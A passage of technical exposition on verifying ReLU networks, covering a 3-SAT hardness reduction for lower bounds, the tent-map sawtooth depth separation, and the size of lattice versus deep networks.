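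Lower bounds on f are hard to verify when d grows. Given a 3-SAT formula, let each s_j contain the functions 1/2 − q for the three literals q of clause j. On the unit cube, f reaches −1/2 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise f ≥ 0 everywhere, so checking whether f ≥ 0 on the cube decides satisfiability. Upper bounds on f are easy to verify. This is the opposite of convex two-layer networks, where lower bounds are easy to verify and upper bounds are hard.

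### The size of a shallow network

These comparisons measure running time against the size of the network, and the same function can have very different sizes in different forms. Let

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

The tent map T rises linearly from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls linearly back to 0 on the second half. Applying T k times gives a sawtooth with 2^k affine pieces, which a deep ReLU network can compute with k hidden layers of two neurons each. A two-layer network needs at least 2^k − 1 neurons to compute the same function, because the sawtooth has 2^k − 1 breakpoints and each neuron adds at most one. For k = 20, the deep network uses 40 neurons, while a two-layer network needs more than a million.

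A two-layer network needs at least 2^k − 1 neurons even to approximate the sawtooth with error below 1/2 at every point. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 2^k + 1 points, so any such approximation must cross the value 1/2 at least 2^k times, and each affine piece can cross it only once.

Lattice networks have the same problem, because every affine function that appears in the output must be one of the g_i, and the sawtooth has 2^k different ones. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that a lattice network may therefore be exponentially larger than a deep network for the same function. They also note the advantage that a lattice network stores each affine function only once, even if the output uses it on many regions. For example, a function with a thousand separate plateaus at height 0 needs only one g_i for all the plateaus, plus those for the slopes between them.

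Converting a deep network to a shallow one does not reduce the work of listing regions. For the sawtooth with k = 20, a verifier goes through about a million intervals either way. The running time is polynomial in the size of the shallow network only because that network is so large.

The deep form can even be easier to verify. Evaluating T at 0, 1/2 and 1 shows that it maps [0, 1] into [0, 1]. Repeating this check for each of the 20 layers proves that the sawtooth stays between 0 and 1. Proving the same property for the equivalent two-layer network by sorting its breakpoints takes over a million evaluations.
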